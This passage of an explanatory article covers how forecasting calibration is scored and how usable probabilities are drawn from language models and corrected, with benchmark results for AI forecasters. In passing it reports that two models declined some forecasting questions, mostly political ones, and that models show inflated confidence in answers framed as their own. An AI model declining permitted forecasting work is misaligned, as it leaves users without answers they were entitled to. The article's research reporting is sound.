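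Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models experimental evidence and asked how likely various biological hypotheses were to be true. The models were much better at ranking the hypotheses than at assigning them calibrated probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their probabilities were too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A laboratory could use the ranking as it stood to choose which hypothesis to test first, but it would need to correct the probabilities before deciding whether a hypothesis was worth the cost of a test.

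### The Brier Index and Metaculus scores

A Brier score of 0.16 means little to most people because its units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a more readable scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Ben scores 60 and Cara about 57. Ben was on the right side of 50% for eight events out of ten, so his 60 is not the percentage of questions he got right.

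The index also makes some gaps look smaller. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters scored 80.3 on one set of questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. The Brier scores behind those figures were about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's squared error was about 50% larger. Both comparisons are correct, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the one that makes the gap look larger.

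Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index reduces to 100 × (1 − |forecast − outcome|). A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 58 if she reports 70% and 70 if she reports 100%. If the index uses the average Brier score over all questions, this incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, and it is already small with ten independent questions.

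Metaculus' peer score adjusts for a question's difficulty by comparing the forecasters who answered it. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and each of the others'. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara gave an event probabilities of 50%, 80% and 95%. If it happened, Cara gets +41, Ben +15 and Ann −56. If it did not, Cara gets −184. If they give the same forecasts for five events and four happen, Ben averages +16.6, Cara −4.3 and Ann −12.3. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a positive score can come from either skill or weak competition.

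A head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two forecasters or teams. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that a team of AI systems averaged −1.25 against a team of professional forecasters over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. Neither peer nor head-to-head scores show whether a loss came from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

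### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's reliability term measures the size of a forecaster's calibration errors but doesn't identify their causes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) attributes differences in accuracy to the three sources in its title. In the paper's example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Someone with no other information should answer 25%.

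| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Has a bias: thinks heads come up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Has noise: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.25 |

The informed forecaster and the noisy one each say 50% half the time and 0% the other half, so both average 25%. They differ only in whether their forecasts correlate with the outcome. The noisy forecaster is badly calibrated even though she has no bias.

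The true probability of a real event is unknown, so the model supposes that each event has a hidden quantity and happens when that quantity is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of this quantity. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average true value. Information is the covariance of the reading with the true value, which measures how much they move together. Noise is the rest of the reading's variance. Satopää and colleagues assume that these quantities follow normal distributions and that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Estimates of bias, information and noise therefore depend on the model, and they require forecasts of many events.

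The split is useful because each problem has a different remedy. Averaging several forecasts cancels noise, but not a bias that all of them share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of human forecasts worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and drew more information from the forecasters. Running a consistently biased forecasting agent ten times and averaging the results would therefore probably do little good.

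### Scoring numeric forecasts

A forecaster who predicts a number instead of answering yes or no might say she is 80% sure that UK growth will be between 0.1% and 0.5%. The simplest check is coverage, the share of such intervals that contain the outcome. Over many forecasts made with 80% confidence, coverage should be 80%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested language models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and their 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time.

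Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could give an enormous interval eight times out of ten and a tiny, obviously wrong one the other two times. Her coverage would be a perfect 80%, and nobody could use her forecasts. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

Here α is the probability left outside the interval (0.2 for an 80% interval), and lower scores are better. The first estimate of growth was 0.4%, inside the interval from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the score would be the width, 0.4. If growth had been 0.7%, the score would have been 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.4. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) combines interval scores at the 50%, 80% and 90% levels with the error of the forecaster's median.

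When the forecast is a full probability distribution, analysts often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every threshold x, the distribution implies a probability F(x) that the number will be at or below x. The CRPS takes the squared error of that probability, as in the Brier score, and adds it up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

H(x) is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 if it was above. Suppose a forecaster gave equal chances to growth of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. If growth is 0.4%, F is off by one-third from 0.2 to 0.4 and again from 0.4 to 0.6, so her score is 2 × 0.2 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.044. Someone who was certain of 0.6% would score 0.2, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The CRPS is strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. Like the Brier score, it reflects both calibration and sharpness, so a forecaster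 with a good CRPS may still have poor coverage.

### Small samples and the choice of bins

Suppose a forecaster gives thirty events a 70% chance. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, the share that happen will vary by luck, with a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084

The standard error for the 70% forecasts is about 8 percentage points, so a calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from about 54% to 86% of those events happen. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 525 forecasts. The ten events forecast at 90% are also weak evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see seven or fewer of them happen about 7% of the time.

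ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. For those thirty perfectly calibrated forecasts, the average gap is about 7 points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster answering the 287 questions on which Wang and colleagues tested AI systems would have an expected ECE of about 0.06 if its forecasts were spread evenly over their ten bins, or somewhat less if they were bunched together. GPT-6 Astra's ECE was 0.058, so the model may have had little or no real calibration error. Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, which is hard to attribute to luck if the questions were independent.

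Using more bins leaves fewer forecasts in each, which makes the upward bias worse, but using fewer can hide errors. Suppose a bin holds ten forecasts of 61%, seven of which come true, and ten forecasts of 69%, six of which come true. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although both sets of forecasts were 9 percentage points off. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that changing from 10 bins to 20 altered one model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model mostly gave confidences of 90%, 95% or 100%, so moving the edge of a bin could put many answers in a different bin at once.

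Several methods reduce these problems:

- Bins with equal numbers of forecasts give a less biased ECE than bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020).
- *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) estimates the bias and subtracts it.
- Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the data choose the bins. Their method sorts the forecasts and merges neighbours until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% meet outcomes of No, Yes, No and Yes. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one bin with a frequency of 50%.

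The last method prevents the analyst from choosing bins that make a model look better calibrated than it is. With only four forecasts, though, the resulting curve would still be almost meaningless.

### Mixed, related and unresolved questions

Opposite errors on different topics can cancel in a pooled reliability diagram, as they did for the conflict and election questions. Averages can also hide overconfidence. Cara was overconfident, but her ten forecasts average 50% and half of her events happened. Splitting the results by topic reveals some of these errors but leaves fewer forecasts in each group. If an analyst splits 300 forecasts into ten topics, one or two topics may well look miscalibrated by chance. It helps to choose the topics before seeing the outcomes.

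Related questions contain less evidence than their number suggests. If thirty questions come in six groups of five, and each group depends on one economic release, a single surprise can produce five misses. A standard approximation for the effective number of questions is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If ρ is 0.5, thirty questions count as only ten independent ones, and the standard error for forecasts of 70% rises from 8 points to about 14. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, treats its questions as independent. The paper says this may overstate the certainty of its comparisons, but that the variety of its questions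 should limit the problem.

Repeated runs of a model on the same question don't add new evidence about the world. Turtel and colleagues collected five forecasts for each of 965 questions, 4,825 in all. To estimate their uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random samples of questions, keeping each question's five forecasts together. Comparing two models on the same questions gives a more precise result than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because both models tend to do badly on the hard questions.

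Measuring calibration while some questions are still unresolved can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events happening by 2030. By 2028, ten have happened, and those questions have resolved Yes. The other 90 are still open because those events could still happen. Anyone who checks only the resolved questions will find that events she put at 20% happened 100% of the time. Metaculus uses a similar example, a question about a Moon landing before 2030, to explain why its scores count the full planned period even when a question resolves early.

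### What a sound calibration report contains

Someone who was not involved should be able to tell from a calibration report whether the result could be luck, and whether it applies to the forecasts they care about. That takes at least the following:

- How the analysts chose the questions, when the forecaster answered, and how many questions are unresolved or unanswered. Wang and colleagues disclose that two models declined some questions, mostly political ones, which means their scores cover a slightly different set.
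- What the forecaster could see. A backtest can leak outcomes, and a model that finds a market price can copy it, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns.
- Whether each forecast is a single run or an average of several, since averaging can change calibration.
- The base rate, and a proper score for the forecaster next to the score from always stating the base rate. A measure of discrimination such as AUROC belongs here too.
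- A reliability diagram with the number of forecasts in each bin. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds bands showing how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray from the diagonal by chance.
- If the report gives an ECE, the rule for choosing bins and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on the same number of questions.
- Confidence intervals that allow for related questions, and separate results for topics and time horizons that the analysts chose in advance.

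For numeric forecasts, a report should give the coverage of the forecaster's intervals at several levels, instead of a reliability diagram, along with the intervals' width. With only thirty questions, the results will often be consistent with the forecaster being either well calibrated or 15 percentage points off.

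## How do you get a usable probability from a language model?

Every score in the previous section requires a probability. People get one from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to its next words, asking it for a number, counting how often its answers to the same question agree, asking it whether an answer is true, or training a classifier on its internal activity. These methods often give different probabilities for the same answer, and the probabilities usually need correcting.

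### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with 95% confidence, the 95% is the chance that the answer is correct. A model with enough information would give 100%. But whether a government will fall this year depends partly on chance, so even the best possible forecaster might have to give 30%. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that most research on reading a model's confidence uses questions with fixed answers, such as maths problems. Its findings may not apply to forecasts.

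On a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer can be converted into a probability for the event. A model that answers "No" with 70% confidence gives the event a 30% chance, so software that records 70% as the forecast is wrong. How well supported the 30% is remains a separate question, since the model could have based it on dozens of similar cases or on a guess. Dai and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own forecasts, and the answers were a poor guide to which forecasts had large errors.

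### Next-word probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence in option B is the probability it assigns to "B" as the next token (a word or fragment of a word). For an answer of several tokens, multiplying their probabilities would give every long answer a low score, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 0.71.

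This requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone can read them from an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, but a company that sells access to a closed model may not provide them.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer questions from four datasets, then measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the full prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction. Chat models tend to open with a full sentence, which probably lowers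 the probability of a one-word answer unless the prompt asks for one.

Training a model to chat also makes these probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after that training. The trained versions, used in the normal chat format, were about 5 points more accurate, but their ECE was 16 points higher.

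### A stated number

Verbalised confidence is a percentage that the model states when asked. It is the easiest number to get because it works with any chatbot. For a forecast, the user can ask directly for the probability of the event, as most forecasting systems do.

Early studies disagreed about how good these numbers are. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that stated numbers were overconfident and that agreement among repeated answers worked better. Those models are now several generations old. Part of the disagreement may also come from measurement. In eight of Kim and Kang's 20 pairings, changing the text before the answer reversed whether the stated number or the token probability was better calibrated.

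A recent small test favours using a model's stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. But when the researchers reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, stated confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 points on average. The rewording would have changed whether 4% to 9% of answers met a minimum confidence of 80%.

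Calibration can also depend on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found stated numbers and token probabilities about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English. On the same test in African languages, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.56 for stated numbers and 0.43 for token probabilities. A stated number may also partly measure how willing the model is to commit to its answer. In an experiment in *Not One Belief* (2026), models gave an answer and a confidence level, then later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

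### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so asking the same question repeatedly can produce different answers. If 40 of 50 answers agree, the agreement score is 80%. This method needs no special access to the model, but 50 answers cost 50 times as much as one.

A model can also repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. Shuffling the options showed that part of the consistency came from a preference for certain positions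 in the list.

These are older models, and the exact rates will differ for current ones. But Meyer and colleagues saw the same problem on easier questions. When they repeated the questions that the models had got wrong, one model gave the same wrong answer every time on four of its nine errors, and the other did so on two of its eight. Asking models from different companies only partly solves this, because Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

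When a model is asked for the same forecast several times, it is better to ask for a probability each time than to count "Yes" answers. Counting can mislead even when the model is well informed, because a model that would put an event at 60% may answer "Yes" ten times out of ten, which gives 100%. Dai and colleagues also found that the spread of the probabilities was a better guide to forecast errors than the model's stated confidence.

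### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True) in 2022. The user shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the next token:

P(True) = probability of "True" / (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front, then divides the total for "True" by the combined total for "True" and "False". If the variants of "True" total 0.60 and those of "False" total 0.20, P(True) is 0.75. The method needs the probabilities of only a small number of tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests just the 20 most likely next tokens.

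P(True) did badly on forecasts. Dai and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and got a Brier score of 0.265, which is worse than always saying 50%. The model's stated probabilities scored better, at 0.157. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No", and once it had argued for one side, it was almost certain to give the matching answer, even when the event itself was uncertain.

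### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and took each question's four options in turn. In one version, the option appeared in the model's part of the conversation, as if the model had already given that answer. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. The researchers then asked for the model's confidence in the option, using three methods. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

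| How they asked | Average rise in six open models | Rise in GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| A percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. In the open models, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. On three other tests, including maths problems, confidence was on average between 8 and 20 points higher when an answer appeared as the model's. If the models had simply been flattering the user, their confidence would have been higher for the user's answers.

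An easy way to reduce overconfidence is to copy the model's answer into a new message and ask there how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered the open models' ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, although the totals above 100% show that considerable overconfidence remained.

In the MMLU test, the researchers supplied the answers that were presented as the model's own, including three wrong ones for every question. The test therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The request for a percentage also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference. None of the tests involved forecasts, so we don't yet know whether the remedy works for them.

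### A classifier on internal activity

While a model reads and writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the model's answer will be right. To train one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations and label each answer right or wrong. A linear probe learns a weight for each activation, and its score is the weighted sum of the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate probe for every combination of layer and position, using several positions just after the question. It then picks the probe that does best on held-out questions and tests only that probe, once.

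A probe requires access to the model's activations, so in practice it needs an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation. It also requires labelled answers for training, and it may learn patterns specific to those answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed close to random guessing outside their training data. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a linear probe that used only the model's activations after it processed the question. The probe transferred to new datasets better than a classifier that used the question's text without access to the model.

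Even a good probe may add little to a prediction based on the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already used the output. AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.06 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the output alone was nearly sufficient. For most people who want a forecast, the practical starting point is the model's stated probability, which then needs to be corrected.

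### Temperature and Platt scaling

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities with a formula fitted to its past forecasts. The formulas usually work on log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T:

new log-odds = log-odds / T

If T is 2, the log-odds of a 90% forecast halve from 2.2 to 1.1, which gives a probability of 75%. Values of T above 1 move forecasts towards 50%, and values below 1 move them away from it. The formula treats "Yes" and "No" alike, so it cannot correct a model's bias towards "Yes".

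Platt scaling can, because it has a second constant:

new log-odds = a × log-odds + b

The analyst picks the values of a and b that give the best logarithmic score on past forecasts. Some versions, including the one Dai and colleagues used, replace the log-odds on the right-hand side with the probability.

Suppose a model has made 200 forecasts. It gave 100 events a 90% chance, and 75 of them happened. It gave another 100 events a 10% chance, and 10 happened. The corrected forecasts should therefore be 75%, with log-odds of 1.10, and 10%, with log-odds of −2.20:

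2.20a + b = 1.10

−2.20a + b = −2.20

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 4.40a = 3.30, so a = 0.75 and b = −0.55. If the model now gives a new event a 70% chance, its log-odds are 0.85, and the correction gives:

0.75 × 0.85 − 0.55 ≈ 0.09

That is a probability of 52%. On the 200 past forecasts, the correction improves the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.139. AUROC stays the same because the correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

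Real gains are similar in size. In a review of its own analyses, Metaculus reports that Platt scaling improved forecasting bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Dai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129 and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.034.

### Averaging several runs or models

Averaging several runs of a model needs no past record. Under the Brier score, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the runs minus their variance. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) describes an agent that forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. WorldAtlas did not display the name, so the average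 had a squared error of 0.32, while the five runs had a mean squared error of about 0.36. In one run, the agent found that the site used static map images, which somebody would have to redraw, and forecast 28%. Averaging reduced the influence of that finding, the best piece of research in the five runs, as well as the influence of the errors.

Averaging several runs of a model helps more when the runs vary a lot. In Dai and colleagues' tests, averaging ten runs of Qwen3-32B, an open model, improved its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, while averaging three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 improved its score only from 0.146 to 0.143. ECE fell by less than 0.015 in both cases, since all runs of a model share its overconfidence. Averaging forecasts from different companies' models should help more, to the extent that their errors differ.

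Some builders average log-odds instead of probabilities, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. The ordinary average of 60% and 98% is 79%, while averaging their log-odds gives 90%. Murphy found a small benefit from using log-odds.

### Extremising

Extremising moves an averaged forecast away from 50%. Mellers and colleagues did this with tournament forecasts. A common method multiplies the forecast's log-odds by a number d greater than 1, which is the same as temperature scaling with T below 1.

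The right value of d depends on how much information the forecasters share. In the earlier example, three people each said 70% based on independent evidence, and their combined evidence justified 93%, so d should be 3. If all three had read the same article, the correct forecast would be 70%, and d should be 1.

In an intermediate case, each of the three has read the shared article and found one equally strong piece of evidence that the others haven't seen. Each has two pieces and gives 84%, but together they have four, which justify 97%, so d should be 2.

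Leaving an average forecast at 70% when 93% is right adds about 0.05 to the expected Brier score, and so does extremising it to 93% when 70% is right. Five runs of one model have the same training and often find the same articles, so there is less reason to extremise their average than that of a crowd with more independent information. Extremising also worsens any overconfidence the model already has.

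Bot builders disagree about whether extremising, or pushing forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, is worthwhile. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament and found that bots that extremised tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. This result was not significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Such correlations can also change between tournaments. Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was associated with higher scores among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, but had no relationship with scores in spring 2026.

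Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* contains conflicting accounts of whether extremising helps. One maker finished 20th with a simple bot, then added extremising and several other features and fell to about 63rd. Two more tried extremising and removed it. Another kept it as an adjustable setting and did better than before, but had also moved to a newer model. None of them isolated its effect. One maker used the word to mean widening the range of numeric forecasts, which makes them more cautious rather than more extreme. Some disagreement is to be expected anyway, because the bots differ in how much their runs have in common and how overconfident they are to begin with.

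### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Platt scaling makes the same correction to every 90% forecast, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues built a calibrator that takes both the question and another model's forecast as input. It is a small language model with about a billion parameters, and it outputs a distribution over possible values of the event's probability. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

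The distribution is a mixture of five Beta distributions, which are curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Each has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Outcomes alone cannot show which spread is right, because each event either happens or doesn't, and only once. The researchers therefore trained the calibrator to match human forecasts as well. For Metaculus questions, they used the spread of individual users' forecasts. For Polymarket, they used the range of prices over the life of the market, which is a rougher stand-in for disagreement.

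They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling, with its two constants, achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in Brier score. Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator can change the order of the forecasts, which is why AUROC rose. The spread of its distribution also tracked forecast errors better than the model's stated confidence did. The average human forecast was still much better, with a Brier score of 0.061.

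### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, is designed to produce a better probability in the first place. It can search the web, open pages and fetch data for up to ten steps. At each step it updates a structured note with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, it also receives the crowd's current forecast.

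Murphy tested the note's effect by running the same agent with and without it in a backtest of 400 questions, averaging five runs of each version. He scored the results with the Brier Index, where higher is better. The note added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the market questions. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the note and 84.2 with it, while repeating the crowd forecast it had seen would have scored 81.5. With the note, repeated runs on these questions also became much more consistent for both Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. Murphy does not know why the models differ.

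The process is "Bayesian" only in form, since the model revises its probability by judgement. Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly, using a model's ratings of how well each search result fitted a Yes and a No outcome. This version scored at most 65.7 on 80 questions, compared with 70.4 for the ordinary agent. Platt scaling did not clearly improve the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent either. With another model, Kimi K2.5, it helped about twice as much when the agent had no crowd forecast to start from, which suggests that there is less to correct when the agent starts with one.

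### When a correction stops working

A correction fitted to a model's errors on one set of questions can fail on another. Dai and colleagues tested their corrections on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that wasn't a source of the fitting data. Platt scaling had improved Qwen3-32B's ECE and Brier score on the original test questions, but it made both worse on Kalshi, raising ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still helped on Kalshi, with an ECE of 0.059 and a Brier score of 0.228, perhaps because it could take the new questions into account.

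In the worked example, the b of −0.55 lowers every forecast because the model had overestimated how often events happen. On a new platform where the model's 50% forecasts are already right, the correction turns them into 37%. That adds about 0.018 to their Brier score, more than the correction removed on the questions used to fit it.

When errors on different topics cancel out, as they did for the conflict and election questions, a single formula fitted to both may change almost nothing. Murphy tested a version of Platt scaling that gives each source of questions its own offset but limits how far the offsets can vary. Changing models also introduces new errors. One bot maker blamed a poor season on switching halfway through to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changing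 conditions among the field's unmet needs.

A correction is safest when fitted to forecasts that the same model made with the same prompt on the same kind of question. The analyst should leave the most recently resolved questions out of the fitting and check that the correction improves a proper score on them. If it doesn't, the uncorrected forecasts are the better choice.

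## How well calibrated are language models about future events?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as professional human forecasters. Less is known about their calibration, and the best-known comparisons with people measure only accuracy. Some recent models show little calibration error, but others with almost the same accuracy show much more.

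### Similar accuracy, different calibration

The question about UK growth comes from FABench, a backtest that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026. They posed 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026 to agents built on eight models. The questions covered nine subjects and included both scheduled events, such as company earnings and central bank decisions, and one-off events, such as product launches. Each agent worked in four settings: without search, with an archive of pages saved before 1 July, with a web search that screened out later information, and with both.

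With both sources, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 on the Brier Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. GPT-6 Astra's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.058, which chance alone could explain. Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, probably too large to be due to chance alone.

Accuracy scores can be this close because calibration error makes up only a small part of them. The two models' Brier scores were about 0.173 and 0.181. Miscalibration adds roughly the square of the typical gap between forecast and frequency, which is about 0.003 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.012 for Claude Opus 5.5, or somewhat more if the gaps are uneven. That difference of 0.009 is easy to miss on a leaderboard, but an average gap of 11 percentage points would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against a 10% risk.

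ECE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have been overconfident, too cautious or biased towards No. A bias towards No is a real possibility because 62% of FABench's questions resolved Yes, while about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament resolved No. A model with that bias would look well calibrated on the Metaculus questions but miscalibrated on FABench.

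Even the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, was only modestly accurate. Its squared error was about 31% lower than that from always saying 50%. Someone who knew only that 62% of the answers would be Yes, and gave that probability every time, would have scored 51.5.

### What search adds

Search made every model more accurate in every setting, as these Brier Index scores from Wang and colleagues show:

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both | Pages read per question (both) |
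|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

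Calibration usually improved too. With both sources, ECE fell for seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139, a change small enough to be due to chance, while its accuracy improved by 1.5 points.

Across the eight models, those that read more pages gained more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points, while Kimi K3 read almost seven and gained 5.8. Because the sample is so small, this is weak evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 would have forecast better if it had read more.

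Agents given both sources did not clearly outperform agents given one. When Wang and colleagues compared forecasts question by question, the agents with both sources behaved much like a third run with the same information and did not pick out the better source.

Search helped less consistently on an earlier set of questions, posed as of 1 March. On 232 of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without search, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the screened web. Part of the reason may be that agents could make only 20 searches and page reads per question in that run, compared with 100 in the later one.

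### Three errors in the research traces

Wang and colleagues also read the agents' research on eight questions to see where forecasts went right or wrong. Search helped when decisive evidence was already public. For example, before the Bank of Korea raised its interest rate in July, models without search gave a 60% to 83% chance that it would hold the rate, because it had done so for a long time. With search, the models found a split vote, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and none put the chance of a hold above 30%.

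The traces also contain three kinds of error:

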